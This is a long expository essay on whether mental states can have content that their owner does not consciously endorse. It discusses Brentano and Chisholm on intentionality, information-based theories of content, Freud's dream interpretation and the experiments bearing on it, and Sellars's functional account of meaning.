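# Mental content without conscious endorsement, and belief in animals and machines

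## What are mental content and conscious endorsement?

Mental content is what a thought, belief, wish or perception is about, together with how it represents things as being. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. The word has no special link with intending, since a belief about Saturn has intentionality as much as an intention to phone the dentist does. People usually know what they believe and want, and can tell others. Philosophers disagree over whether this knowledge is essential. Psychoanalysis depends on the view that a mental state can have content, and serve a function for a person, even when that person neither accepts nor recognises it.

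A man's father left the family house to the man's younger brother. The man says sincerely that he bears his brother no grudge. Yet he remembers every birthday in the family except his brother's, hears his brother's good news as boasting, and has a cold four out of every five years that his brother hosts Christmas. His wife concludes that he resents his brother and believes, deep down, that his brother talked their father into leaving him the house.

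The belief she ascribes to him has a content, which can be stated by the clause "that his brother talked their father into leaving him the house". It also involves an attitude, the stance he takes towards that content. He could have feared the same thing, wondered about it, or hoped for it if he wanted grounds to contest the will. A state such as belief, desire or intention that is directed at such a content is a propositional attitude. Niel (2020), in *Intentionality and the Logico-Linguistic Commitment*, traces the term to Bertrand Russell's work of 1918.

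The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* recounts Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list, which illustrates how desires differ from beliefs. A shopper uses the list as instructions, so if the basket does not match it, the shopper has made a mistake. A detective who follows the shopper and writes down each purchase may end up with an identical list, but if that list does not match the basket, the list is wrong. Desires are like the shopper's list and beliefs are like the detective's. Resentment involves both, since the man believes that something happened and wishes it had not.

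### Four senses of endorsement

Whether the man consciously endorses this belief depends on what the phrase means, and it can mean at least four things.

Calling a mental state conscious can mean that it is felt. There is something it is like to have a toothache or to feel sudden dread, and philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. Calling a state conscious can also mean that whoever has it can report it. This is close to Ned Block's notion of access consciousness. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for the direct control of action and speech. People usually report a state with an avowal, a sincere first-person statement such as "I'm angry with him".

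The phrase can also mean that the owner judges the content true. That judgment is about the brother and the will, and someone could make it without thinking about his own state of mind. Finally, the phrase can mean that the owner stands by the state on reflection, which means he has considered it, keeps it as his own, and treats it as a good reason for what he does. Only these last two are strictly forms of endorsement, since a person can feel a pang, or report one, without accepting anything.

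These can occur separately in ordinary life. A nervous flyer feels her fear and reports it freely, but judges that the plane is not in danger. Most people who believe that five is a prime number can report the belief and would defend it, though they feel nothing in particular while holding it. A more self-aware man with the same brother might say that the brother did persuade their father, and that he is angry about it but would rather not be. He judges the content true but disowns the anger.

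There is more disagreement about whether a subject can feel a state that it cannot report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block interprets experiments on vision as showing that people consciously experience things they have not attended to and so cannot report. Defenders of the global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to information being widely available in the brain, reject that interpretation.

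The man with the Christmas colds cannot report his belief, judges its content false when asked about it, and would disown it if he found it in himself. He may still feel something when the phone rings. If his wife kept pressing him, he might say "I suppose I must resent him", inferring it from the same evidence she has, much as he would infer a neighbour's resentment. He could then report the state and still not judge that his brother did anything wrong.

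### Brentano's thesis and Chisholm's three marks

Whether his wife could be right depends on what it takes for a state to have content. The modern discussion starts with the philosopher Franz Brentano, who revived a medieval idea under the name "intentional inexistence" in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Someone who loves must love something, and someone who judges must affirm or deny something, but that thing need not exist. Brentano held that all mental phenomena have this directedness and that only mental phenomena have it: "No physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it." In a later appendix he explained what puzzled him. If one thing is larger than another, or causes it, both exist. But when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist, so Brentano doubted whether thinking of a thing was a true relation.

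In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave this view its usual name, "Brentano's thesis", in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*. Five years later, in *Perceiving*, he restated it as a claim about the sentences we use to describe directed states, rather than about the states themselves, and he found three marks of such sentences.

The first concerns existence. Neither "Diogenes looked for an honest man" nor its negation, "Diogenes did not look for an honest man", implies that there are any honest men or that there are none. By contrast, "Diogenes sits in his tub" implies that there is a tub.

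The second concerns truth. "James believes there are tigers in India" does not imply that there are tigers in India or that there are not, and neither does its contradictory, "James does not believe there are tigers in India." Chisholm included the contradictory to rule out sentences such as "He is able to visit India," which leaves open whether he will go but whose contradictory, "He is not able to visit India," implies that he will not.

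The third mark concerns substitution. Most people in 1944 knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but it does not follow that people knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command. The name and the description refer to the same man, yet replacing one with the other turns a true sentence into a false one. Logicians call such sentences intensional, with an s, a word often confused with "intentional". Substitution fails because people think of a thing in one way rather than another, which the philosopher John Searle calls aspectual shape.

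Chisholm counted a sentence as intentional if it had at least one of the marks, and he relied on this for "know" and "perceive". Nobody can know that there are tigers in India unless there are some, so sentences about knowledge lack the first two marks and qualify by the third alone. Niel objects that Chisholm took the third mark from the logician Gottlob Frege's work on language and gave no reason to connect it with the aboutness of minds. The example of the brothers suggests a reason. Suppose the brother is also the anonymous donor who paid for the man's daughter's operation. The man resents his brother but is grateful to the donor. To predict what the man will do at Christmas, we have to know whether he is thinking of this person as his brother or as the donor, so the failure of substitution reflects something real about his state of mind.

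Chisholm's version of the thesis is that people can describe everything non-mental without using intentional sentences, but to describe believing, wanting or perceiving they must either use such sentences or bring in special terms that they need for nothing else. He supported the second part by trying out definitions that use neither. In the simplest, to expect an event is to be in a bodily state that the event would satisfy and its absence would upset. Jones, for example, expects to meet his aunt at the railway station. If he meets her but takes her for someone else, his state is not satisfied, and if he meets a stranger and takes her for his aunt, it is. Repairing the definition means adding what Jones takes the woman to be, then what station he believes he is in and whether he is looking for her. Each addition brings back the kind of term the definition was supposed to replace.

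The wife's inference depends on the same kind of background. Missing Christmas is a sign of resentment only if the man knows who is hosting and isn't staying away just because he hates the drive.

### The objection from sentences about possibility

An objection to the first half of the thesis, associated with the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, is that many sentences that have nothing to do with minds show the same logical behaviour. Sentences about possibility are an example. The solar system has eight planets, but the number of planets could have been less than seven, if two of them had never formed. It is false that eight could have been less than seven. "Eight" and "the number of planets" refer to the same number, yet exchanging them turns a truth into a falsehood, as in the Eisenhower example.

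Chisholm's second mark excludes simple claims of possibility for the same reason it excludes "He is able to visit India", but it does not exclude claims of contingency. "It is a contingent matter whether there are tigers in India" does not imply that there are tigers there or that there are none. Its contradictory does not imply either one, since what is not contingent may be necessary or impossible.

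Claims about laws and causes raise the same problem. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, borrows two terms from the logician W. V. Quine, "cordate" for a creature with a heart and "renate" for a creature with kidneys. It happens that all cordates are renates and all renates are cordates. Mammals are more likely than flatworms to have heart failure because they are cordates, but it seems false that this is because they are renates.

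Chisholm had already allowed that we sometimes use such sentences about the non-mental world. He claimed only that we do not need them. "This weapon, suitably placed, is capable of causing the destruction of Boston" passes one of his tests, but we can say instead that if the weapon were suitably placed, Boston would be destroyed. We can replace "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" with a statement about which keys produce which slip. The cash register paraphrase works well, but the weapon paraphrase is less convincing, since "would be destroyed" still describes what is possible and has the same logical peculiarities as "capable of". If physics and engineering cannot do without "would" and "could", then we do need sentences of this kind to describe the non-mental world.

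The test also fails in the other direction, by missing some cases of aboutness. Speaks gives the example of a blue line on a town map that stands for the local river. A sentence that says this reports a clear case of aboutness, yet it stays true if we use another name for the river. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who saw the novelist Romain Gary in the street. She thereby saw Émile Ajar, whether or not she knew that Ajar was Gary's pen name.

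So the marks are neither necessary nor sufficient for content. Place (1996) discusses a more radical version of the worry from C. B. Martin and Karl Pfeifer, who argue that all the usual characterisations of intentionality fit purely physical dispositions. A fragile glass, for example, is in a sense directed at a shattering that may never happen. Place recognises that one could therefore reject the usual characterisations and look elsewhere for the essence of the mental. It seems more sensible to keep Chisholm's marks as a fair description of how people talk about beliefs, and to look for the nature of content in the states themselves.

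### Information, use and error

Since the 1980s philosophers who want to find a place for content in the physical world have mostly looked to three conditions.

One is that the state carries information. On Fred Dretske's standard account, a thing's condition carries information about a property if, by a law of nature, the thing would not be in that condition unless the property were present. The height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about the temperature, and smoke carries information about fire. This relation is somewhat selective, as thought is. A compass needle carries information about where north is but not about where polar bears live, even if they all live in the north, because no law keeps them there. But the relation is less selective than thought. If temperature and pressure vary together by law, a thermometer carries information about both, whereas a person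 can have a belief about the temperature without having one about the pressure.

The more serious problem is that information in this sense cannot be false. If smoke appears only where there is fire, it cannot wrongly indicate fire. A belief, though, can be false and still keep its content, so an account of content has to allow for error. Chisholm had made this point against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who proposed to define what a word means for a speaker by the things the speaker is willing to apply it to. If Karl, a German speaker, mistakes a fox for a dog and calls it "Hund", Carnap's definition counts the fox among the things "Hund" covers for him, so he has applied the word correctly.

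A theory of content must therefore separately allow for error, and there are several proposals for how it could. Speaks lists Robert Stalnaker's proposal that a state's content is whatever would cause it in ideal conditions for knowing, and an early proposal of Dretske's that the content is whatever the state was correlated with while the creature was learning. On either proposal, if something else later causes the state, that counts as an error.

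Ruth Millikan appeals to biological function instead. Hearts still exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is a heart's function, and a heart that stops has failed at it. Millikan claims that nothing can represent without a function, because without one it could not go wrong. She does not claim that having a function is enough, since hearts and stomachs have functions but represent nothing. The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that this confuses two kinds of failure. Imagine a rabbit that bolts at ten passing shadows, only one of which is a hawk. Its alarm system has been wrong nine times, yet it has done what natural selection kept it for. Burge's objection is to the idea that biological success and failure can account for the error condition, not to the condition itself.

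The remaining condition is that the system uses the information a state carries. On Millikan's account, one mechanism produces a representation and another consumes it, and both benefit. If nothing in the system ever used the information, the state would not represent anything for that system. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain for neural networks in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, showing that a system contains some information does not show that the system uses it. An observer who can read the information off the system's inner state has found a correlation. To show that the system relies on the information, the observer has to change that state and see whether the behaviour changes too.

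We can use these conditions to compare the resentful man with the rings in a tree trunk and with a printed notice that reads "The bridge is closed".

| | Carries information | The system uses it | Can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man's belief about his brother | Not if the belief is false, though he recognises his brother reliably | Yes, if it guides what he does | Yes |
| Tree rings | Yes, about age and about wet and dry years | No | No |
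| The printed notice | Only while the people who post it are reliable | Drivers use it; the paper does not | Yes |

The tree's rings carry more reliable information than either of the other examples, but they are the worst candidate for mental content. Some trees grow two rings in a bad summer, so a forester who counts them will get the age wrong. The mistake is the forester's, because the tree only grew in response to the weather, and no part of it uses the rings to track its age.

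The man's case is almost the reverse. If his brother never spoke to their father about the house, the man's belief is false and carries no information about any such conversation. The wife's claim depends on how the belief is used. A state with that content must cause the forgotten birthdays and the colds, which could instead come from, say, shyness or a dislike of large dinners. She cannot alter his brain to check, but she can see whether he changes when he learns something new. If a letter turned up in which the father explained that the house was his own idea, and the man read it and was well the next Christmas, that would be good evidence that the belief had been causing the colds. The test is not perfect, because resentment can outlast its grounds, but it doesn't require him to admit to the belief.

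### Original and derived content

The printed notice passes the error test, as beliefs do, but nobody thinks that the paper has a mind. It also causes trouble for Brentano, since "This notice means that the bridge is closed" implies neither that the bridge is closed nor that it is open. The usual answer is that ink marks mean something because people use them to mean it. Chisholm approvingly quotes the philosopher John Hospers, who compares the meaning of a sentence to the light of the moon, which one must go to the sun to analyse. Philosophers call such content "derived", and they call content that does not depend on any further content "original". Brentano's thesis then becomes the claim that only minds have original content.

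Speaks describes the best-known attempt to explain how language gets its meaning from thought, a two-step account that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. First, what an expression means in a community depends on what speakers mean, or would mean, by using it. Second, what a speaker means depends on the beliefs she intends to produce in her hearers by getting them to recognise that intention. Critics reply that people also use language to think, without addressing an audience. Not everyone agrees that language should be explained in terms of thought. Sellars modelled thought on talk, and held that the content of both lies in their inferential role, which consists of what entitles a person to a claim, what follows from it and what it rules out.

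Daniel Dennett rejects the sharp contrast. On his view, natural selection designed human minds much as engineers design instruments, so even original content is a product of something else. He may be right about where minds come from, but the notice and the man still differ. The notice means what it does because road crews and drivers treat it as having that meaning. The man's belief, if he has it, does not get its content from how his wife interprets him, since he would go on believing whatever he believed before even if she misread him.

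None of these criteria involves consciousness. Chisholm's marks concern existence, truth and substitution. Carrying information is defined by lawful correlation, use is defined by causes and effects inside a system, and the proposals about error appeal to learning, ideal conditions or biological history. A philosopher who thinks that content requires consciousness could still be right, but would need a further argument, for instance that original content has no other possible source. Some have offered one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Searle, who holds that a state is not truly mental unless it is available to consciousness, and Galen Strawson, who makes conscious experience the criterion of the mental. Any such argument must also specify which of the four senses of endorsement it concerns. For example, a proof that every belief depends in some way on feeling would not show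 that the man must agree with his wife before she can be right about him.

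## How did Freud argue that dreams have a meaning the dreamer does not recognise?

Sigmund Freud argued that dreams have a meaning, but that the dreamer usually does not know what it is. Most of the medical writers on dreams whom he read in the 1890s thought that dreaming was a bodily process and not a mental act. They compared it to the noise a piano makes when someone who cannot play runs his fingers over the keys. Freud, a Viennese neurologist, had begun to treat hysteria and phobias by having his patients talk, and they told him their dreams. He came to think that the public, with its omens and dream-books, was nearer the truth than the doctors.

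In *The Interpretation of Dreams*, Freud (1900) says that to interpret a dream is to replace it with something that fits into the chain of the dreamer's mental acts as "a link of definite importance and value". In lectures he gave in Vienna during the First World War, he defined the meaning of a mental process as the intention it serves and its place in a mental sequence. He was discussing slips of the tongue, including one by the president of a parliament who opened a session by declaring it closed. Freud took the slip to mean that the president wanted to be rid of the session.

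For Freud, a dream's meaning is more than what the dream depicts. Someone who dreams of a theatre knows that the dream is about a theatre. Freud also claims that a thought about something else caused the dream, and that the dream serves a purpose for the dreamer. We can accept one of these claims without the other. For example, regret about a marriage might cause a dream about a theatre that serves no purpose.

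### From the dream to the thought behind it

Popular dream interpreters used two methods. Some replaced the whole dream with a similar story, as Joseph did when he told Pharaoh that seven lean cows eating seven fat ones meant seven years of famine. Others looked up each item in a dream-book, where a letter might stand for vexation and a funeral for an engagement. Freud thought both methods worthless, but he kept the dream-book's practice of interpreting a dream piece by piece. He dropped its list of translations because he thought the same image could mean different things for different people. He later made an exception for some symbols, most of them sexual, which he believed an analyst could translate without the dreamer's help.

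Patients new to the method could seldom say anything about a dream as a whole, so Freud divided the dream into parts and asked what came to mind about each. The patient rested with closed eyes and had to report every thought, however trivial, silly or embarrassing. Freud called this free association. If a patient objected that a thought was irrelevant, Freud took the objection as a sign that the thought was important.

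One woman remembered that as a child she had often dreamt that God wore a pointed paper hat. The dream sounds like nonsense without her associations. Her family used to put a hat like that on her at meals to stop her from checking whether her brothers and sisters had more food than she did. She had also heard that God sees everything. She said the dream meant that she saw everything too, even when her family tried to prevent it.

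Freud needed a reason to think that associations lead back to what produced the dream, and not just to whatever else is on the patient's mind. He used an analogy with forgotten names. He once could not remember the name of the small country that contains Monte Carlo. He stopped trying and let other names come to mind: Monte Carlo, Piedmont, Albania, Montevideo, Colico. Montenegro soon replaced Albania. Then he noticed that four of the names contained the syllable "mon", and he remembered "Monaco". The missing name had shaped the substitutes, so he could use them to find it. He thought that the parts of a dream were substitutes of the same kind.

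The analogy with recalling a forgotten place name holds up to a point. Someone who recovers the name recognises it at once and can check it in an atlas, but a dreamer who arrives at a thought by free association has no such reference to check it against.

### The dream-work and the censorship

Freud distinguished a dream's manifest content, which is the dream as the dreamer remembers and reports it, from its latent content, which is the thoughts and wishes behind it. He called the processes that turn latent content into manifest content the dream-work. Interpretation works back from the manifest content to the latent content.

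One of these processes is condensation. A dream is much shorter than the thoughts behind it, and a single figure in it can stand for several people. The figure may look like one acquaintance, dress like another and do the job of a third, while the dreamer knows that it is really a fourth. Freud compared the result to several photographs taken on the same plate.

Displacement shifts the emphasis, so that what was central to the latent thoughts becomes marginal in the dream, or drops out and leaves only a remote allusion. Freud illustrated this with a joke in which a village's only blacksmith commits a capital crime, and the court hangs one of the three village tailors instead because the village cannot do without a blacksmith.

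Freud also held that dreams turn thoughts into pictures. He asked his audience to imagine replacing a newspaper's political editorial with a series of drawings. People and objects would be easy to draw and abstract words would take some ingenuity, but words such as "because" and "but" would be lost. This loss is relevant to his view that unconscious processes ignore logic. One patient dreamt that his family was sitting at an unusually shaped table. He had seen one like it at the house of a family called Tischler, a name that comes from *Tisch*, German for "table". The Tischler father and son had a peculiar relationship, and the patient said that he had the same sort of relationship with his own father. Freud took the table to mean that the patient's family was just like the Tischlers.

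Freud supposed that dreams hide their meaning because they are censored. He described a respectable woman of fifty who dreamt during the war that she went to a military hospital and offered herself for "service". Whenever she or one of the officers was about to say what kind of service she meant, the words became a murmur. Freud compared the murmurs to the blank spaces that the wartime censor left in newspapers. He warned his audience not to picture the censor as a little man in the brain, because he used the word only for a relation between opposing tendencies. He said the censoring tendencies are those the dreamer accepts and feels at one with in waking life.

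In Freud's theory, the way a wish appears in a dream depends partly on whether the dreamer would consciously endorse it. He thought the woman's wish appeared as a murmur because she would disown it if she found it in herself. If she had been willing to stand by it, she could have dreamt about it openly.

### The three bad theatre tickets

Freud discussed one short dream several times in his lectures. The dreamer was still young but had been married for ten years. She dreamt that she was at the theatre with her husband and that one side of the stalls was empty. He told her that Elise L. and her fiancé had hoped to come too, but could get only bad seats, at three for 1 florin 50, which of course they had to refuse. She thought that they had not missed much.

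| Part of the dream | What she said about it | What Freud made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Elise and her fiancé | Her husband had just told her that Elise, who was about her age, was engaged | This news set off the dream |
| The empty stalls | The week before, she had paid extra to book a play early, then found one side of the stalls almost empty; her husband teased her about it | She had been in too much of a hurry |
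| 1 florin 50 | Her sister-in-law had received 150 florins as a present and rushed off to spend it all at a jeweller's | Another foolish hurry, and a sum a hundred times as large |
| The number three | Nothing, unless it was that Elise was three months younger than she was | No clear link at first |
| Three tickets for two people | Nothing | The absurdity stands for the judgment "it was absurd" |

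Freud concluded that the latent thought was that it had been absurd to marry so early. Elise's engagement showed the dreamer that she too could have found a husband later. In the version in *Dream Psychology* (Freud, 1920), she could have had one "a hundred times better" if she had waited.

All the processes of the dream-work appear in this example. The latent thoughts centre on hurry, but nobody in the dream is in a hurry, so the emphasis has moved. Going to the theatre replaces getting married, which turns an abstract regret into a scene. The bad seats stand for the husband and the tickets for the marriage, but they also draw on the real booking and the sister-in-law's jewellery.

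The woman accepted the interpretation, but it surprised her. She had not known that she thought so little of her husband, and she could not say why she did. She accepted that she had the thought because Freud's reasoning persuaded her, which is different from lying awake one night and judging that she had married too soon.

Freud's reading is more convincing about hurry than about the number three. Two separate associations concern people who hurried to spend money and regretted it or looked silly, and a friend who had taken her time prompted the dream. But Freud's explanation of the number three changes. At first he links it only to Elise's age. In *Dream Psychology* it stands for the "three such men" whom the woman could have bought with her dowry. Later in the lectures, after he has introduced his list of symbols, it stands for a man. If an interpreter can treat a number as an age gap,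 a count of husbands or a sexual symbol, he will nearly always find something that fits. This criticism does not apply to the theme of hurry, which does not depend on the number.

### Freud's case for unconscious mental states

Many of Freud's contemporaries would have said that the woman could not have had this thought before she was aware of it, because mental states are conscious by definition. To answer them, Freud needed an argument that did not rely on dreams.

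Freud found an example of an unconscious idea in hypnosis. A hypnotist might order a man to open an umbrella half an hour after he wakes. The man wakes and remembers nothing of the hypnosis. At the set time he feels an urge to open an umbrella, and does so without knowing why. Freud discussed cases of this kind in *A Note on the Unconscious in Psycho-Analysis* (1912). The man is conscious of the idea of the action but not of the order that makes him act. The idea of the order must therefore have been, in Freud's words, "active and unconscious at the same time".

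This experiment has an advantage over any dream because the hypnotist knows what the order was and can change it. If he mentions a window instead of an umbrella, and the man then opens a window, the content of the order explains the difference. Some psychologists are sceptical about hypnosis. Nicholas Spanos, for example, argued that subjects try to do what the hypnotist expects and may know more than they admit, in which case their behaviour would be a poor example of an unconscious idea at work.

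Freud had also seen the French physician Hippolyte Bernheim at work in Nancy in 1889. Bernheim gave a man a series of hallucinations under hypnosis, woke him, and asked what had happened. The man said that he remembered nothing. Bernheim insisted that he did know, and the man's memory gradually returned, hazily at first and then completely. Since nobody had told him the answers in the meantime, Freud inferred that he had known them all along without knowing that he knew. Freud thought that dreamers know the meaning of their dreams in the same way. But Bernheim could tell a real memory from a guess because he knew what he had suggested, and an analyst who presses a patient for the meaning of a dream has no such check.

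In *The Unconscious* (1915), Freud used everyday experience to argue that some mental acts are unconscious. Conscious thought is full of gaps. Ideas come to us from sources we cannot identify, and we reach conclusions without knowing how. Freud argued that we can make sense of these episodes only if we suppose that unconscious mental acts connect them. He added that most of what a person knows is out of mind at any given moment. As LacanOnline's *Reading ‘The Unconscious’* (2010) explains, Freud held that such latent states can be ideas, purposes or resolutions, and that they differ from conscious ones only in not being conscious. He did not regard this as a discovery of psychoanalysis.

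The same essay compares the unconscious with other people's minds. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so we infer them from what the person says and does. Freud proposed that when I do something I cannot connect with the rest of my mental life, I should explain it as I would if someone else had done it. He saw that, because the thoughts we infer in other people are conscious, this argument might seem to lead to a second consciousness inside each of us. He replied that a consciousness unknown to its own possessor was harder to make sense of than an unconscious mental state. It would also be difficult to stop at two consciousnesses, since the hidden processes are often as separate from one another as from conscious thought.

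None of this requires repression, Freud's term for forcing a thought out of consciousness. Wakefield (2018), in *“Unconscious” as “Mental and Not Conscious”*, argues that readers have missed this because they take the whole case to rest on neurotic patients. He distinguishes the descriptive unconscious, which includes every mental state that is not conscious at the moment, from the dynamic unconscious, which includes only the repressed ones. Calling a thought repressed already assumes that thoughts can be unconscious, so repression cannot prove that they can. Pushing a thought out of consciousness might destroy it, or might leave behind a physical disposition to have the thought again or a separate stream of consciousness.

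Wakefield adds that Brentano, who had taught Freud, warned that anyone who argues for unconscious mental states must start from well-established facts. Doctors in Freud's time disagreed about almost everything to do with hysteria, so a sceptic could easily have doubted the 1912 *Note*'s claim that a hysterical woman may vomit because of an unconscious idea that she is pregnant. It was harder to doubt that people remember things they are not thinking about, or that they solve problems without knowing how.

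The most serious alternative is that when we are not thinking of something, only a physical trace of it remains, which becomes mental again when we remember. Freud answered that nobody could say anything useful about the trace in physical terms, while we can describe the latent state in the same terms as a conscious one. Neuroscience has weakened his point about the physical trace, but his point about describing the latent state is still strong. To explain why the man opened an umbrella and not a window, we have to mention what the order was about. A state that carries that content and guides his actions meets the usual criteria for having content, whether or not he is aware of it. A person can accept this and still reject everything Freud said about dreams, because his claims about dreams require evidence about particular thoughts and dreams.

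### Does a match in content show a cause?

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) and later papers that Freud had no evidence that the thoughts he connected with dreams had caused them. A thought and a dream may share a theme without either having caused the other. Grünbaum used the example of marks on a beach shaped like a human foot. We can infer that someone walked there only because we also know that wind and water hardly ever make such marks. To infer in the same way that a thought caused a dream, we would need to know how often dreams resemble their dreamers' thoughts by chance.

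Free association makes the problem worse because the patient starts from the dream, so the dream may have called up the thought that is supposed to explain it. In another of Freud's cases, a sceptical patient dreamt that people were praising Freud's book on jokes, and then came something vague about a canal. She had no associations to the canal. The next day she remembered a joke in which an Englishman quotes the French saying that there is only one *pas*, or step, from the sublime to the ridiculous. A French speaker agrees, and says that it is the Pas-de-Calais, the strait between France and England. Freud concluded that behind the admiration in the dream she thought his book was ridiculous. He considered whether the joke had only come to her after the dream, and dismissed the idea. But someone who has spent a day trying to connect something with a canal may well think of a joke about the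 English Channel.

Hopkins (2006), in *The interpretation of dreams*, defends Freud's reasoning by pointing out that we routinely infer causes from content. If someone sings the national anthem, we infer that they wanted to sing it, because that desire accounts for the words, the notes and their order. Each further match between the desire and the singing makes coincidence less likely. The same reasoning applies to the simplest dreams. When Freud ate anchovies in the evening, he often dreamt of drinking cool water and then woke up thirsty. Few people would doubt that the thirst caused the dream.

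Hopkins sets out the pattern more formally in *Psychoanalytic and Scientific Reasoning*. In successful action, a desire that P brings about P, which causes the belief that P, and the belief ends the desire. In wishful imagining, the desire that P directly causes an experience as if P, which quiets the desire for a while. A dream of drinking can therefore quiet the desire to drink temporarily, although the dreamer drinks nothing. For more complicated dreams, Hopkins adds a step in which a waking motive produces a wish, which then produces the dream. He supports the whole sequence by inference to the best explanation, so we should accept it if it explains the dream and the associations better than any alternative.

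Freud's main example is a dream he had in July 1895. He had been treating a family friend, whom he calls Irma, with partial success. His colleague Otto told him that she was "better, but not quite well", and Freud heard this as a reproach. That evening he wrote up her case for Dr M., a senior colleague, to justify himself. In the dream Irma turns out to have an infection. Dr M. confirms it, and everyone knows that Otto caused it by giving her an injection, probably with a dirty syringe. *Psychoanalytic and Scientific Reasoning* lists parallels between the dream and Freud's waking thoughts. Freud did not want to be responsible for Irma's pains, and the dream gives them a physical cause that was not his to treat. He had found Otto's remark thoughtless, and in the dream Otto gives a thoughtless injection. He was hoping that Dr M. would clear him, and in the dream Dr M. identifies the infection.

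This is a good, though limited, answer to Grünbaum. Hopkins requires that we know the waking motive independently of the dream and that the two match closely enough to rule out coincidence. Both conditions seem to hold here. Freud's wish to justify himself led him to write a case history before he went to sleep, so the dream cannot have been the source of the motive.

But the reply is most convincing for motives the dreamer already recognises, such as Freud's annoyance with Otto. Freud's later associations led to guilt about a patient who had died from a drug he prescribed, and to a friend who died addicted to cocaine after following his advice. Hopkins thinks these memories also shaped the dream, and they may have, but we connect them with it only because Freud thought of them afterwards. The theatre dream raises the same difficulty. Hopkins proposes checking such motives against the rest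 of a person's life, much as the man's wife in the earlier example could look at more than one Christmas. Another useful test would be to shuffle the sets of associations to several dreams and ask independent judges to match each set to its dream. If they did no better than chance, the parallels would show only that Freud was good at finding them.

### What dream experiments support

Experimenters can avoid much of Grünbaum's objection by supplying the thought themselves. Daniel Wegner, Richard Wenzlaff and Megan Kozak did this in *Dream Rebound* (2004), with about 300 students. Each student chose a person they knew and spent five minutes before bed writing down their thoughts. Some had to avoid thinking about the person, some had to think about them, and others wrote freely after mentioning them. The next morning they reported their dreams. Those who had suppressed the thought dreamt about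 the person more than the others.

This fits Freud's idea that what we push away by day comes back at night, but it fits the rest of his theory less well. The effect was just as strong for people the students were not attracted to, so desire does not seem to have driven it. The suppressed person also appeared openly enough for raters to count the mentions, so these dreams needed no decoding. In a later experiment by Josie Malinowski and colleagues (2019), 77 people suppressed either a pleasant or an unpleasant thought for five minutes every evening for a week. The unpleasant thoughts returned in dreams more often. If dreams mainly fulfilled wishes, we might have expected the reverse, though a Freudian could reply that an unpleasant thought can conceal a wish.

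The students knew what they had been trying not to think about. Robert Stickgold and colleagues (2000) came closer to a case in which the dreamer cannot recognise the source. They had people play the computer game Tetris and asked them what they saw as they fell asleep. Many saw falling blocks. So did three patients with severe amnesia, who could not remember playing the game and so did not know where the images came from. This imagery occurred at the edge of sleep and replayed an experience without expressing any hidden thought, but it shows that what a person sees in a dreamlike state can have a source the person cannot identify.

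Research on the brain has more often counted against Freud. In 1977 Allan Hobson and Robert McCarley proposed the activation-synthesis hypothesis, based largely on recordings from cats. They argued that during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the brainstem sends irregular signals to the higher parts of the brain, which make "the best of a bad job" by assembling them into a story. On this view dreams are strange because the signals are disorderly, and no censor is needed to explain the strangeness. But the brain still draws on the dreamer's memories and worries to make the story, and Hobson later said that dreams do have meaning and that it is undisguised.

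The neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who is sympathetic to Freud, found evidence against part of the hypothesis. He studied more than 300 neurological patients and found that some had stopped dreaming after forebrain damage, although the brainstem areas that generate REM sleep were intact. One of the forebrain regions involved contains pathways for wanting and seeking. This suggests that motivation plays a part in dreaming, which is a much weaker claim than Freud's.

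Freud claimed that every dream fulfils a wish. His best evidence came from children and from people in need. A 22-month-old boy named Hermann, who had reluctantly given away a basket of cherries, reported the next morning that he had eaten them all. Members of an Antarctic expedition dreamt about dinners and tobacco, and about a postman who explained why the letters were late. To extend the claim to unpleasant dreams, Freud said that the dream-work sometimes fails to remove a painful feeling, that an anxiety dream openly fulfils a wish the dreamer has rejected, and that a dream of punishment fulfils the wish of the censoring part of the mind. These explanations cover so many cases that it is hard to imagine a dream that would count against the claim.

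The theatre dream shows that the rest of Freud's account depends little on his claim that dreams fulfil wishes. Freud conceded that latent thoughts can be warnings, resolutions or worries as well as wishes. He traced the woman's dream to a girlish curiosity about what happens after marriage, which the dream satisfied by putting her in the theatre while Elise had to stay outside. But he said that an analyst could use the interpretation without considering this wish. By 1920, in *Beyond the Pleasure Principle*, he had accepted exceptions. People who had survived accidents or the trenches kept dreaming that they were back there, and Freud could no longer find a wish that these dreams fulfilled.

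## How does Sellars explain the content of a thought?

Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) held that a thought gets its content from its function, just as a sentence gets its meaning. He set this out most fully in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Freud had claimed that the woman who dreamt of the theatre unknowingly regretted marrying early, but he did not explain in general what gives a thought one content rather than another. Sellars's account explains this without requiring the thinker to be aware of the thought.

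Sellars started with speech, which anyone can hear, and used it to explain what thoughts are. Most people would instead start with thought, saying that words mean something because we use them to express our thoughts, and that each of us knows what a thought is from having conscious ones.

### Meaning as a job

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, Sellars took statements about what a word means to classify the word by its function. When a German teacher tells her class that "rot" means red, she is telling them that "rot" has the same function in German as "red" has in English. Sellars thought that philosophers misread such statements when they take them to relate a word to some further thing, its meaning, and ask whether that thing is an idea in the mind or an abstract property of redness.

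She offers them a familiar word, "red", as a sample and tells them that "rot" is another word of that kind. She is telling them more than that the two words have the same use. A Korean speaker who knew neither language could learn that "rot" and "red" have the same use and still have no idea what either means. Her statement helps only people who can already use "red".

Sellars invented a notation called dot quotes to make this explicit. A word between dots becomes a common noun, like "corkscrew", and applies to anything in any language that functions in a relevantly similar way to that word. English "red", French "rouge" and German "rot" are all •red•s. The teacher's sentence becomes "'Rot's, in German, are •red•s", with "are" replacing "means". Sellars therefore called "means" "a specialized form of the copula", the copula being the verb that joins a subject to its description, such as "are"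 in "whales are mammals".

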